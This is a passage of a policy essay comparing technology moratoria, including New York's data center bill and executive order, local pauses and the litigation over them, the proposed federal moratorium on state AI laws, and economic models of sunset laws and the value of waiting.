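Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* reported that the Responsible Data Center Development Act appeared late on a Monday. Both houses passed it that Thursday, June 4. The Assembly vote was 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

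A bill passed by the New York legislature would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for one year from issuing permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Projects already under construction could continue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

The bill's other rules would outlast the pause. Regulators would create separate classes of electricity and water rates for large data centers, which would make it easier to charge them for the costs they cause. Developers would have to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources, fund benefits for nearby communities, and go through a local public hearing before building. Even 5-megawatt data centers would have to pay prevailing wages, train workers, and use iron and steel made mostly or entirely in the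 United States.

The state would also have to study the effects of data centers. Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reported that the study would be due within eighteen months of the bill becoming law, so the pause could end six months before then. Maine's drafters had scheduled the study to be due before the pause ended. The gap matters less in New York's bill because permits would resume under the new rules.

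#### The governor's order

Before the vote, Governor Kathy Hochul had said that such decisions should be left to municipalities. But on July 14 she imposed a statewide pause through Executive Order No. 62, without signing or vetoing the bill. Her office said an order could address residents' concerns sooner (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

Her staff also said the bill raised complicated policy questions that needed more negotiation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, said she was "really supportive" of the governor's approach and expected the talks to produce clearer guidelines for public hearings. Assemblymember Bill Conrad was less satisfied and asked BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, "Why wouldn't she just sign our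 bill?" Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in that year's election, thought any moratorium was too broad and wanted communities to judge each application.

Hochul described the order as a one-year pause, but it contains no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final environmental impact statement and findings (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). The order is therefore a task-force pause, and a slow study would prolong it.

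| | Responsible Data Center Development Act | Executive Order No. 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Passed on June 4, awaiting the governor's decision | In force since July 14 |
| Size of data center | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| End of the pause | After one year | When the final environmental statement and findings arrive |
| Study | Report within eighteen months | Environmental statement, expected to take about a year |
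| Rules after the pause | Rates, renewable energy, hearings, wages and community benefits | None guaranteed, though agencies must consider new rules on water and payments for the grid |

#### Where the bill stood in December

In September, Hochul had not yet acted on the bill or hundreds of others, and legislators were touring possible data center sites to rally support for it (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The law firm Hodgson Russ had predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she would probably veto the bill by the end of the year because her order already covered much of what was in it.

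Hochul won re-election in November. Environmental groups wrote to her again (NY Renews, *Gov Hochul*, 2026), and Gonzalez renewed her campaign for the bill. On December 2, Dalban reported that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk (*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig, once it arrives she has ten days to sign it, veto it, or sign it on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes.

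If Hochul vetoes the bill, her order will still stop the largest projects for now, but she or a later governor could revoke it without a vote. Cuddy & Feder's *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development*, another law firm's note, asks whether state agencies could achieve most of the bill's goals without a moratorium. They could achieve some, since New York's utility regulators already set electricity rates, and earlier in 2026 Hochul told them to write rules that would make data centers supply their own power. But requirements on the wages private developers pay and the steel they use probably need a statute.

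### Washington State: rules or a moratorium first

Six years after SB 6280, Washington is having a similar argument about data centers. On November 30, 2026, Governor Bob Ferguson and two Democratic legislators announced that they would seek what Ferguson called "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the entire United States", but they did not propose a pause. A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups asked for a three-year moratorium on construction to protect communities at risk (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

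The legislators have not finished their bill. The ideas under discussion would make developers pay for electricity without raising other customers' rates, tighten standards for water use, and require data centers to help meet the state's clean energy goals. Operators would have to report how much electricity and water they use, and could not sign nondisclosure agreements with public agencies about their projects. Sundberg reports that Ferguson also plans to abolish a tax break that he described as practically the only one data centers have left. Ending it would bring the state $25 million a year.

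Most of these ideas were in House Bill 2515, which failed in the state Senate earlier in 2026 after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. In 2020 Microsoft had supported state rules that mainly bound the agencies buying its software, whereas HB 2515 would have raised the company's own costs.

The failure of HB 2515 also shows the main weakness of starting with direct regulation. Companies can keep building until the rules pass, so those that dislike the rules only have to block the bill. A moratorium could give developers a reason to want rules, but a Senate that rejected HB 2515 may be no more willing to stop construction.

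### Oversight and rules written in haste

Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, object to relying on pauses. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, they stress the need to hold companies accountable.

A pause on new permits does not apply to existing data centers. Hochul's order, for instance, does not change what a data center already running in New York pays for electricity. A legislature that has adopted a pause may also feel less pressure to write rules, as in California, which wrote none during its three-year pause on facial recognition in body cameras.

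Supporters of a pause can reply that rules written in haste favor the companies already building. Those companies know the costs and technical details that legislators are still learning, and they can afford lobbyists while a bill is being considered. New rules also tend to exempt existing arrangements, as SB 6280 did for contracts signed before it took effect. Many of the projects a weak rule was meant to govern may be finished by the time a legislature corrects it.

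Legislatures can rush pauses as well as direct regulation. New York's bill, which contained both, passed within days of its introduction. A pause can also favor companies already building, because it exempts their projects and holds back their competitors. Some states have passed rules without a pause. In July 2026, New Jersey enacted three laws on electricity costs, including one that creates a separate process for setting data centers' rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release urging New York to follow.

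The reply is more persuasive for data centers than for facial recognition. A police department can change how it uses software on the day a better rule takes effect, although it cannot undo a wrongful arrest. A data center may run for decades on a site and a water supply that officials approved under the old rules. Regulators can still change its electricity rates or require its operator to report water use, but they can't easily make the operator move it.

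## What a pause covers and what the law allows

A finished data center is hard to undo, so developers and residents often argue most about which projects a pause will stop. This question comes up with every kind of pause. A three-year ban with wide exemptions may stop fewer projects than a six-month ban with none.

### Buying, using, funding and permitting

If a law bans only the use of facial recognition, a police department can still buy the software and have it ready when the ban ends. If the law bans only purchases, the department can keep using what it already owns. A legislature can also withhold money, as the federal facial recognition bill would from states without a similar moratorium.

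San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition covered both buying and using the technology, so it also applied to city employees' iPhones, which can unlock by recognizing the owner's face. Spivack and Garvie cite it as an example of an unintentionally overbroad ban. They say the December amendment let employees use face unlock, but Wired reported a narrower change. According to Wired, the original ordinance made the phones illegal even with the feature switched off, and the amendment let departments own such products if they needed the other features and had no good alternative, but employees still had to type a passcode.

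The supervisors could have avoided the problem by defining the banned activity as identifying people other than the device's own user. But a definition can also be too narrow. If the ban covered only live cameras, for instance, detectives could still search old photographs.

A pause on building usually works through permits, and its drafters must choose which stage of permitting to stop. inewsource (2026) reported that Imperial County, California, kept receiving and processing applications during its 2026 pause but could not approve any. Maine's LD 307 would have stopped agencies from accepting them. Imperial's approach shortens the delay after a pause because developers can finish their paperwork during it. It also creates a queue of projects that will be ready for approval under the old rules if the county has not written new ones when the pause ends.

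### Public bodies, private firms and size

Most American bans on facial recognition cover only public bodies. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. A city can restrict its own departments by giving them orders, while a rule for businesses draws more opposition and a greater risk of lawsuits. But a ban that leaves businesses out has a gap if the police can ask a shop to run a search for them.

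Data center pauses usually apply to private developers, and many exempt small projects. New York's bill and executive order measure size by electricity demand, with thresholds of 20 and 50 megawatts. Durham County, North Carolina, exempts data centers with less than 100,000 square feet of floor area from its nine-month pause on applications for new and expanded facilities, which runs through May 2027.

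Residents asked the Durham commissioners to remove that exemption, but the foundation that runs the Research Triangle Park, a local business park with 400 companies, asked them to keep it. The commissioners kept it and passed the pause 4–1. The Haw River Assembly, a river protection group, objects in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* that floor area is a poor guide to how much water a data center needs, because water demand follows electricity use. A small building packed with powerful chips can use more water and electricity than a large one with older equipment.

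A threshold in megawatts fits those concerns better, but a developer might split a 60-megawatt project into several smaller ones to stay below it. Drafters can prevent this with a rule that counts neighboring projects under common ownership as one.

### Emergencies and projects under way

Suppose Port Ansel's council bans police use of facial recognition "except in an emergency". A detective could call almost any serious case an emergency, and nobody would check. The council could instead limit the exemption to an immediate danger to someone's life, and copy the AI Act's rule that police who start using the technology without permission must apply for permission within 24 hours.

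Projects already under way are harder to deal with, as the dispute over the mill in Jay showed. Exempting every project that has applied for a permit encourages developers to apply as soon as they hear of a coming pause. A legislature can discourage this by exempting only projects that reached a certain stage before the bill was introduced. But if it exempts too few, the pause may conflict with the law on vested rights.

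A developer has a vested right when a project has gone far enough under the old rules that the government must let it continue under them. States differ on when a project reaches that point. In California, the developer generally needs a building permit and must have done substantial work in reliance on it. In Washington State, a complete application for a building permit is enough. North Carolina's law on local moratoria exempts several kinds of project unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. These include projects on which a developer has spent substantial sums in good faith under a valid approval. A pause could therefore stop a project in California that it would have to exempt in Washington.

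### Tahoe-Sierra and the taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that permanently removes all economically beneficial use of land is generally a taking, without any need to weigh the government's reasons. Landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that this holding should also apply to a moratorium.

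The Tahoe Regional Planning Agency stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around the lake from August 1981 to April 1984 while it wrote a regional plan. Runoff from development was feeding algae and clouding the water. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for those 32 months, so the agency had taken it for that time and owed them compensation.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a court must consider an owner's whole property, including its future use. Land that nobody can build on for 32 months still has value because the owner can expect to build later. Stevens also worried that automatic compensation would make ordinary permit delays very expensive and push planners into hasty decisions.

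Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that a temporary ban on all use resembles a lease, which the government would have to pay for. He counted the restrictions as lasting almost six years, because a court order had kept owners from building after the moratorium ended.

Under the ruling, a court can still find that a moratorium is a taking after weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Stevens added that courts might view moratoria longer than a year with "special skepticism". The usual remedy for a taking is compensation, so the government may be able to keep the restriction if it pays.

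Most data center pauses restrict owners less than the Tahoe moratorium did. They typically last a year, and owners can still farm the land or build warehouses on it. *Tahoe-Sierra* offers weaker support for a conditional ban, because without an end date an owner cannot count on building later. But if the ban covers only data centers, the owner can still use the land in other ways, which makes a claim under *Lucas* difficult.

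### Emergency ordinances

A local government normally has to give notice and hold hearings before it changes its zoning rules. During those weeks, developers can apply for permits under the old rules and may gain vested rights. Many states therefore let local governments adopt a short emergency pause quickly, but under stricter conditions.

In California, a city or county can adopt an emergency pause on land use for 45 days if four-fifths of its governing body votes for it. After a public hearing, the same majority can extend the pause to a total of up to two years. Mendocino County's supervisors used this procedure in September 2026, when they adopted a 45-day pause and scheduled a hearing for October 6 on extending it (Cox, 2026, *Supes Approve 45-Day Data Center Moratorium*).

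The governing body must also find that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat", and that granting permits would cause that threat. Officials who want a pause because they do not yet know what harm a technology will do may find this requirement hard to meet.

### The 2026 lawsuits

**Hill County, Texas.** In May 2026, the county's commissioners voted 3–2 to stop new data centers outside its cities for one year, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). RCM Hill, a developer with rights to buy land in the county, filed a $100 million suit on May 27. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally lack zoning powers. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) alleges that the three officials who voted for the pause knew it was illegal and violated their oaths of office.

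After the commissioners rescinded the pause, RCM Hill dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, WilmerHale reports. No court decided whether the pause was lawful. Shane Brassell, who heads the commissioners court, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he still considered the pause a success and that the checklist replacing it had a stronger legal basis.

On February 11, 2026, commissioners in Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month pause on data centers to study their effects on water, energy and infrastructure, according to the county's *Data Center Moratorium*. Eco TIP, a developer that had planned a 750-megawatt data center on land zoned for heavy industry, sued the county that spring over the pause, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

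In its complaint, Eco TIP (2026) claimed vested rights under North Carolina statutes. It said it had spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county zoning permit that confirmed data centers were allowed on the site. A state judge has since exempted the developer from the pause, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. That exemption would leave projects without vested rights subject to the pause until it ends in February 2027.

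**Imperial County, California.** Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer and developer, wants to build a data center of nearly a million square feet, which would be the state's largest. In June 2026 the county supervisors adopted a 45-day emergency pause and created an advisory committee. In July they extended the pause by ten months and fifteen days. Rucci had said the board could not stop projects it had already approved, but the county's lawyer said no pending application had vested rights, to his knowledge (inewsource, 2026).

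Rucci's company sued, and Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled against the county on August 21. Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) explains what was wrong with each ordinance. In the first, the county found only that new permits "may result" in development that conflicts with zoning rules it was considering. In the extension, the county changed this to "would result" and showed that officials would soon issue the permits without the extension. But it still referred only to "concerns regarding adverse effects", and a conflict with rules that do not yet exist is not in itself a threat to public health, safety or welfare.

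The county could have met this test fairly easily. Jones wrote that if the county had stated facts showing how the permits would threaten the public, he would not have reweighed those facts or decided whether they were true. A few sentences on how much water or power the pending projects would use and who could face shortages as a result might have been enough.

Rucci still could not build after winning. Jones refused to order the county to process his applications in a particular way. In a separate case, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the project's approval because county officials had illegally shielded it from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The county announced on August 31 that it was drafting a new pause to address Jones's ruling (Imperial County, 2026). On October 6, the supervisors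 voted to reinstate the freeze (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*).

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to another data center moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can refile.

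The threat of a lawsuit can also stop a pause before it starts. Laissle (2026) reported in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* that officials in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a proposed pause after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges. A $100 million claim may frighten a county with a small budget even if the developer is unlikely to win.

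The counties had difficulty in these cases mostly because they were local governments. A state legislature does not need a grant of zoning power or an emergency finding to pass a pause, and it can amend its own statutes on vested rights. It still has to respect constitutional protections for property, so a state pause that stops a half-built project could still be challenged.

### Counting local restrictions

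In August 2026, Georgetown Climate Center cited the largest recent count of local data center restrictions, a finding by the news site Heatmap that local governments had enacted more than 530 laws to "ban or restrict" data center development. That description covers permanent bans and lasting limits as well as pauses, so the figure does not mean that 530 places have moratoria. Hunter reported a later, narrower count of more than 300 local moratoriums in force in early November, which leaves out other restrictions and pauses that have ended.

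### A moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, members of Congress used "moratorium" for nearly the opposite purpose, proposing to stop states from regulating AI so that companies could continue developing and selling it with fewer rules. The House included the proposal in a large budget bill that it passed on May 22. The proposal would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

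The proposed AI moratorium was a fixed-term pause on state regulation. Frazier and Thierer (2025) defended it in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, noting that legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in five months. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, as well as general laws, such as those against fraud or discrimination, if they applied equally to AI and to comparable systems without AI. Opponents objected that the proposal would take away the states' traditional power to protect their residents without requiring Congress to pass any protections of its own.

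Frazier and Thierer compare the proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. Congress extended that moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016, so the limit on AI laws might also have lasted longer than ten years.

The Senate rewrote the proposal to make the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money, partly to satisfy rules that limit budget bills to budgetary matters. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a shorter, five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

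Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill late in 2025 but could not get enough support. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and to draft a federal law that would override them. In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for that law.

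Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. An executive order cannot do this by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution forbids the state's rule. Congress can preempt state law directly by passing a law, and the effect on state pauses would depend on what those pauses restrict.

**Private use of AI.** A pause like Portland's, which stops businesses from using facial recognition, would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. It would probably not qualify as a general law, because it restricts software but not a security guard who recognizes faces from memory.

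Most data center pauses would probably have remained valid under the House text because they restrict buildings, whether or not the computers inside run AI. A state pause limited to "AI data centers" would have been easier to challenge under the House text because its definition of AI systems included hardware. The December order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms.

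**Police use.** The order also excluded states' own purchase and use of AI from the proposed law. The House text had no such exclusion, but a state could have argued that Congress had not clearly taken away its control over its own police. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court let Missouri bar its cities from selling telephone service, even though a federal law prohibited states from stopping "any entity" from doing so. The Court required a clearer statement from Congress before it would limit a state's control over its local governments.

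A state might also protect a pause by carefully choosing the concern it cites, as California did with its nuclear moratorium, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1983. This works only if Congress has left that concern to the states. The House proposal would have covered laws that regulate AI systems whether the state's reason was safety, privacy or cost.

The House text would have blocked enforcement without repealing any state law. A state's conditional ban would have remained law and become enforceable again after ten years. A two-year pause adopted in 2025 would have expired in 2027 without stopping anything.

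## How to choose between the four

Most state legislatures can lawfully choose any of the four instruments. The best choice depends largely on who will control the next bill on the subject and how much anyone will learn while the restriction lasts. Economists have a simple model of each factor.

### Bargaining over the default outcome

Most legislators vote on bills that a committee or its chair puts in front of them, and if they reject a bill, the existing law continues. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this gives the proposer, whom they call the agenda setter.

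Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter is a school board or public agency that asks voters to approve a budget and wants the largest one it can get. Voters can only accept or refuse, and if they refuse, they get a fall-back budget that the law fixes in advance. A voter accepts any proposal at least as good as the fall-back, so a worse fall-back lets the setter ask for more. In Oregon, for example, a school district could levy an amount based on its 1916 finances without a vote. In many districts that amount was zero. They predicted that voters in those districts would approve larger budgets than voters in similar districts with a higher fall-back.

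The same reasoning applies to a pause. In this invented example, Port Ansel's council rates policies on facial recognition from 0 (banned) to 10 (unrestricted). The member whose vote decides the majority wants 3. The committee chair, who alone can bring a bill to a vote, wants 9. Each prefers policies closer to their own number, and the deciding member votes yes if they consider a bill exactly as good as the default.

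Suppose the deciding member wants policy at 3. If a fixed-term pause has lapsed, inaction leaves policy at 10, seven steps away. The chair proposes 9, and the member accepts because it is one step closer. If a conditional ban is in force, inaction leaves policy at 0, only three steps away. The member will then accept nothing above 6, so the chair has to settle for 6.

Suppose the deciding member wants 7 and the chair wants 1. Under a standing ban, the member accepts 1 because it is slightly better than 0. After a lapse, the member can hold out for at least 4.

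| Deciding member wants | Chair wants | Result if inaction means unrestricted use (10) | Result if inaction means a ban (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Under either a conditional ban or a fixed-term pause, the deciding member does better when the chair dislikes the default. A majority that wants tight limits and expects a permissive chair should choose a conditional ban. A majority that wants fairly free use and expects a hostile chair should choose a fixed-term pause.

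A moderate default can be even better. If the law in the first case defaulted to 4, the deciding member would refuse anything higher, and the chair would have to leave it at 4. The labeling rule in Indiana's cultivated meat law is a default of this kind.

Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar lesson about a proposal in Congress to make federal programs expire unless members renewed them every five years. An agency that Congress could not do without might use the threat of expiry to win a larger budget. They thought a fall-back budget above zero would control spending on important programs better.

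The model covers a single vote in which the chair knows what everyone will accept and nobody trades favors. The chair has only one person to persuade, so the model can't produce a deadlock like the one after California's lapse. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, models Congress, where a bill may need the support of the median House member, the sixtieth senator and the president. He argues that renewal depends on whether these three can accept the law that would return when the temporary one expires, not on the temporary law itself.

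Suppose Port Ansel's mayor can veto bills and wants 8, while the deciding member still wants 3. If passing nothing would lead to 10, both would prefer anything between 6 and 10 to that outcome, so they can agree on new rules. If it would lead to 5, the member will accept only a lower number and the mayor only a higher one, so nothing passes. Legislators are therefore more likely to replace an expiring pause if everyone with a veto wants to change what would follow it in the same direction.

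### What an end date changes

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) compares laws that expire with laws that last until repealed. A temporary law is usually easier to pass at first, and its opponents may not bother to seek repeal if it will end in two years anyway. But supporters who want to keep it must later pass it again. Gersen finds no general reason to think that either kind takes legislators more effort overall.

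An end date gives future legislators a reason to return to the subject. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs in Congress, according to research Gersen cites. Under a conditional ban, a chair who supports the ban can choose never to schedule a bill to lift it.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognized risks. Legislators know little at first and are likely to make mistakes, which a second vote lets them correct. People also tend to overestimate a danger after a recent, vivid event, and an end date gives the alarm time to fade before legislators commit long-term. A company that will need legislators' votes again also has more reason to tell them the truth about its product.

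These arguments support putting an end date on any early law, including one that permits a technology under rules, as Virginia's did. They don't show that a legislature should ban the technology in the meantime. Gersen also warns that people behave differently under a law they expect to end. Data center developers might wait out a one-year pause but move to another state after a permanent ban, so legislators would learn little from the pause about the effects of a ban. He expects legislators to learn more under temporary laws when the new information comes from sources other than the laws' effects, such as scientific research.

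### How often legislatures renew temporary laws

The benefits of a second vote depend on legislators using what they have learned. Gersen found that Congress does so unevenly, and that neither renewal nor expiry was the norm. Congress extended a tax credit meant to encourage hiring despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect. It let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years.

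*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) casts doubt on the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation, although most of the Israeli temporary laws it covers had expired. Such laws grew from 3.49 percent of the legislation enacted by the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth.

Texas agencies end on set dates unless the legislature continues them. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. These led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programs outright, about one for every fourteen reviews, and to abolish another 54 by transferring or consolidating them. So many agencies may survive because their staff and clients lobby to keep them. Subsidies have similar defenders. Eyal-Cohen's *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (2021) describes one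 that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was extremely hard to repeal.

Fewer people usually depend on a technology pause than on an agency or a subsidy. People can still come to depend on a pause, as some farmers did with the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops.

People may also get used to whatever law is in force. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three survey experiments in Israel, the first with 1,206 participants, on whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means of interrogation. Participants were more willing to approve a temporary measure when it appeared as a compromise, and more willing to extend an existing measure than to approve a new one.

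The participants were members of the public, and they considered a very different question from whether to pause a technology. The result on compromise fits the history of California's body camera ban, but the result on extension doesn't. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, object to making a law temporary merely to overcome opposition to it.

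Kysar (2011) prefers permanent laws and doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her case compelling for tax law but think she applies it too broadly. None of this research measures how often technology moratoria end or what replaces them, so it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to a particular pause.

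### The value of waiting for information

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions about whether to develop natural land. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the valley once the dam is built. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that a calculation based only on today's estimates leaves out.

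Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it is a reason to wait only when there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

Suppose a hypothetical technology would bring a state $10 million in benefits over the two years a pause would cover and $60 million afterward. There is a 30 percent chance that using it at all, even briefly, would cause an irreversible loss of $120 million, for example by contaminating an aquifer. The expected loss is therefore $36 million. If a study proves the technology harmful, the state will keep it banned.

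| Choice | Calculation | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 10 + 60 − 36 | 34 |
| Pause, and the study settles the question | 70% of 60 | 42 |
| Pause, and the study teaches nothing | 60 − 36 | 24 |
| Allow it under rules that cost 8 and halve the expected loss | 10 + 60 − 8 − 18 | 44 |

The study's answer is worth $18 million ($42 million minus $24 million). The pause costs $10 million in lost benefits, so a successful study leaves the state $8 million better off than allowing the technology now. If the study might fail, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 56 percent (10 divided by 18).

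The 18 and the 8 correspond to two measures that are easy to confuse. The 18 is the quasi-option value, which is what learning is worth once the state has decided to wait. The 8 is the net gain from waiting, which is the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use to analyze business investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) sets out this difference.

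Direct regulation can do better than even a successful pause. Rules that cost $8 million would leave the state better off if they cut the expected loss by more than about 44 percent. Whether they can do that depends partly on engineering. Requiring lined storage ponds might protect an aquifer effectively, but requiring a published annual report would not.

A late study, like New York's on biometrics in schools, can use up the gain from a pause. Suppose the study in the invented example takes twice as long, and the state loses another $10 million in benefits. Even if the study were conclusive, the pause would then be worth $35 million, barely more than allowing the technology at once. The study would need a better than 95 percent chance of being conclusive to justify waiting.

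The result also depends on the assumption that any use causes the whole loss. Suppose instead that a harmful technology would do $20 million of damage in the first two years and $100 million later, and that the damage would be obvious by the end of that period. The state could allow the technology, watch it, and stop it if it proved harmful, which would be worth $46 million, more than the successful pause. If harm builds slowly and officials can see it and stop it, a legislature has much less reason to wait.

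### When nobody acts on the study

The calculation so far assumes that the legislature does what the study recommends. If it may do nothing, the state must also compare the risk that a harmful technology comes into use after a fixed-term pause with the risk that a safe one stays illegal under a conditional ban.

Under the original numbers, if the study is certain to succeed but there is a 50 percent chance that the legislature then does nothing, the fixed-term pause is worth $33 million and the conditional ban $21 million. The conditional ban does worse because the technology is probably safe, so inaction is more likely to waste its benefits than to prevent a loss. Both are now worth less than allowing the technology from the start.

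If the possible loss were above $200 million, the conditional ban would be the better of the two pauses, because letting a harmful technology return would then be the costlier mistake. The size and likelihood of the harm therefore affect both whether a legislature should pause and which default it should choose.

A task-force pause that ends when the report arrives has much the same weakness as a fixed-term pause. New York reduced the risk of inaction by letting an official decide. According to Gersen, an agency given such power may protect a policy from a later legislature that dislikes it, but may also move the policy away from what the original legislature wanted.

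### What the models leave out

The calculation treats the chance that the legislature does nothing as fixed, but companies and campaigners lobby to change it, and they will spend more on lobbying when the default is against them. Each expiry date also gives legislators another opportunity to seek support from groups that want the law renewed or ended. Gersen suggests that temporary laws may allow smaller groups to lobby too, because a short-lived advantage costs less to win than a permanent one.

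**A pause may move the use elsewhere.** A company that can't build a data center in one county may build it in the next. If the worry is local water, the pause still protects the first county. If the worry is greenhouse gas emissions, the county may lose jobs and tax revenue without reducing emissions.

**Harm from delay.** The example treats the benefits lost during the pause as money the state can do without for two years. But a pause can also cause permanent losses. A patient may die before a treatment becomes legal, or the police may fail to find a kidnapped child whom facial recognition would have identified. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when a company buys equipment it can't use for anything else. A legislature should therefore look for irreversible losses from both the technology and the policy.

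The models also add everyone's gains and losses together. A data center may benefit a whole state while its neighbors bear the noise, and an expected value of $34 million does not show whether anyone will compensate those neighbors.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The 30 percent may be the least realistic part of the example, because nobody can estimate a new technology's risks that precisely. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people can't foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

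A pause keeps people from coming to depend on a technology, so strict rules remain easy to impose. But it also prevents the use that would show which rules are necessary. If a royal commission had studied cars for two more years while none were on the road, it would probably not have predicted suburbs, traffic jams or climate change.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct later. A legislature could follow this advice by permitting a small trial during a pause. Port Ansel might let one detective unit use facial recognition for a year, with an outside examiner checking every match. The council would learn the software's error rates in its own city without the whole department coming to rely on it. A trial makes sense only if the city can correct or compensate for any harm, so it is a poor choice for a technology that could cause a disaster in a single use.

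### The case for adaptive regulation

Another response is to regulate at once and update the rules through periodic reviews as officials learn more. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default approach, mainly because officials have little information at first and the technology keeps changing. In Port Ansel, the council might begin by allowing searches only for violent felonies, then widen or narrow the list of eligible crimes every two years based on the department's error records.

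The paper treats extreme risks and opportunities separately. It advises officials to specify the extreme outcomes that concern them and to use scenarios to imagine how these might happen. If the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe, waiting for evidence from the technology's use is dangerous, and the case for a pause or a ban is stronger.

It also warns that people respond to regulation by getting around it or pushing back politically. Officials should therefore prepare to cope with some of the harm as well as try to prevent it. For example, if police can avoid a warrant rule by asking another agency to do the search, defendants still need a right to learn about the search and challenge it.

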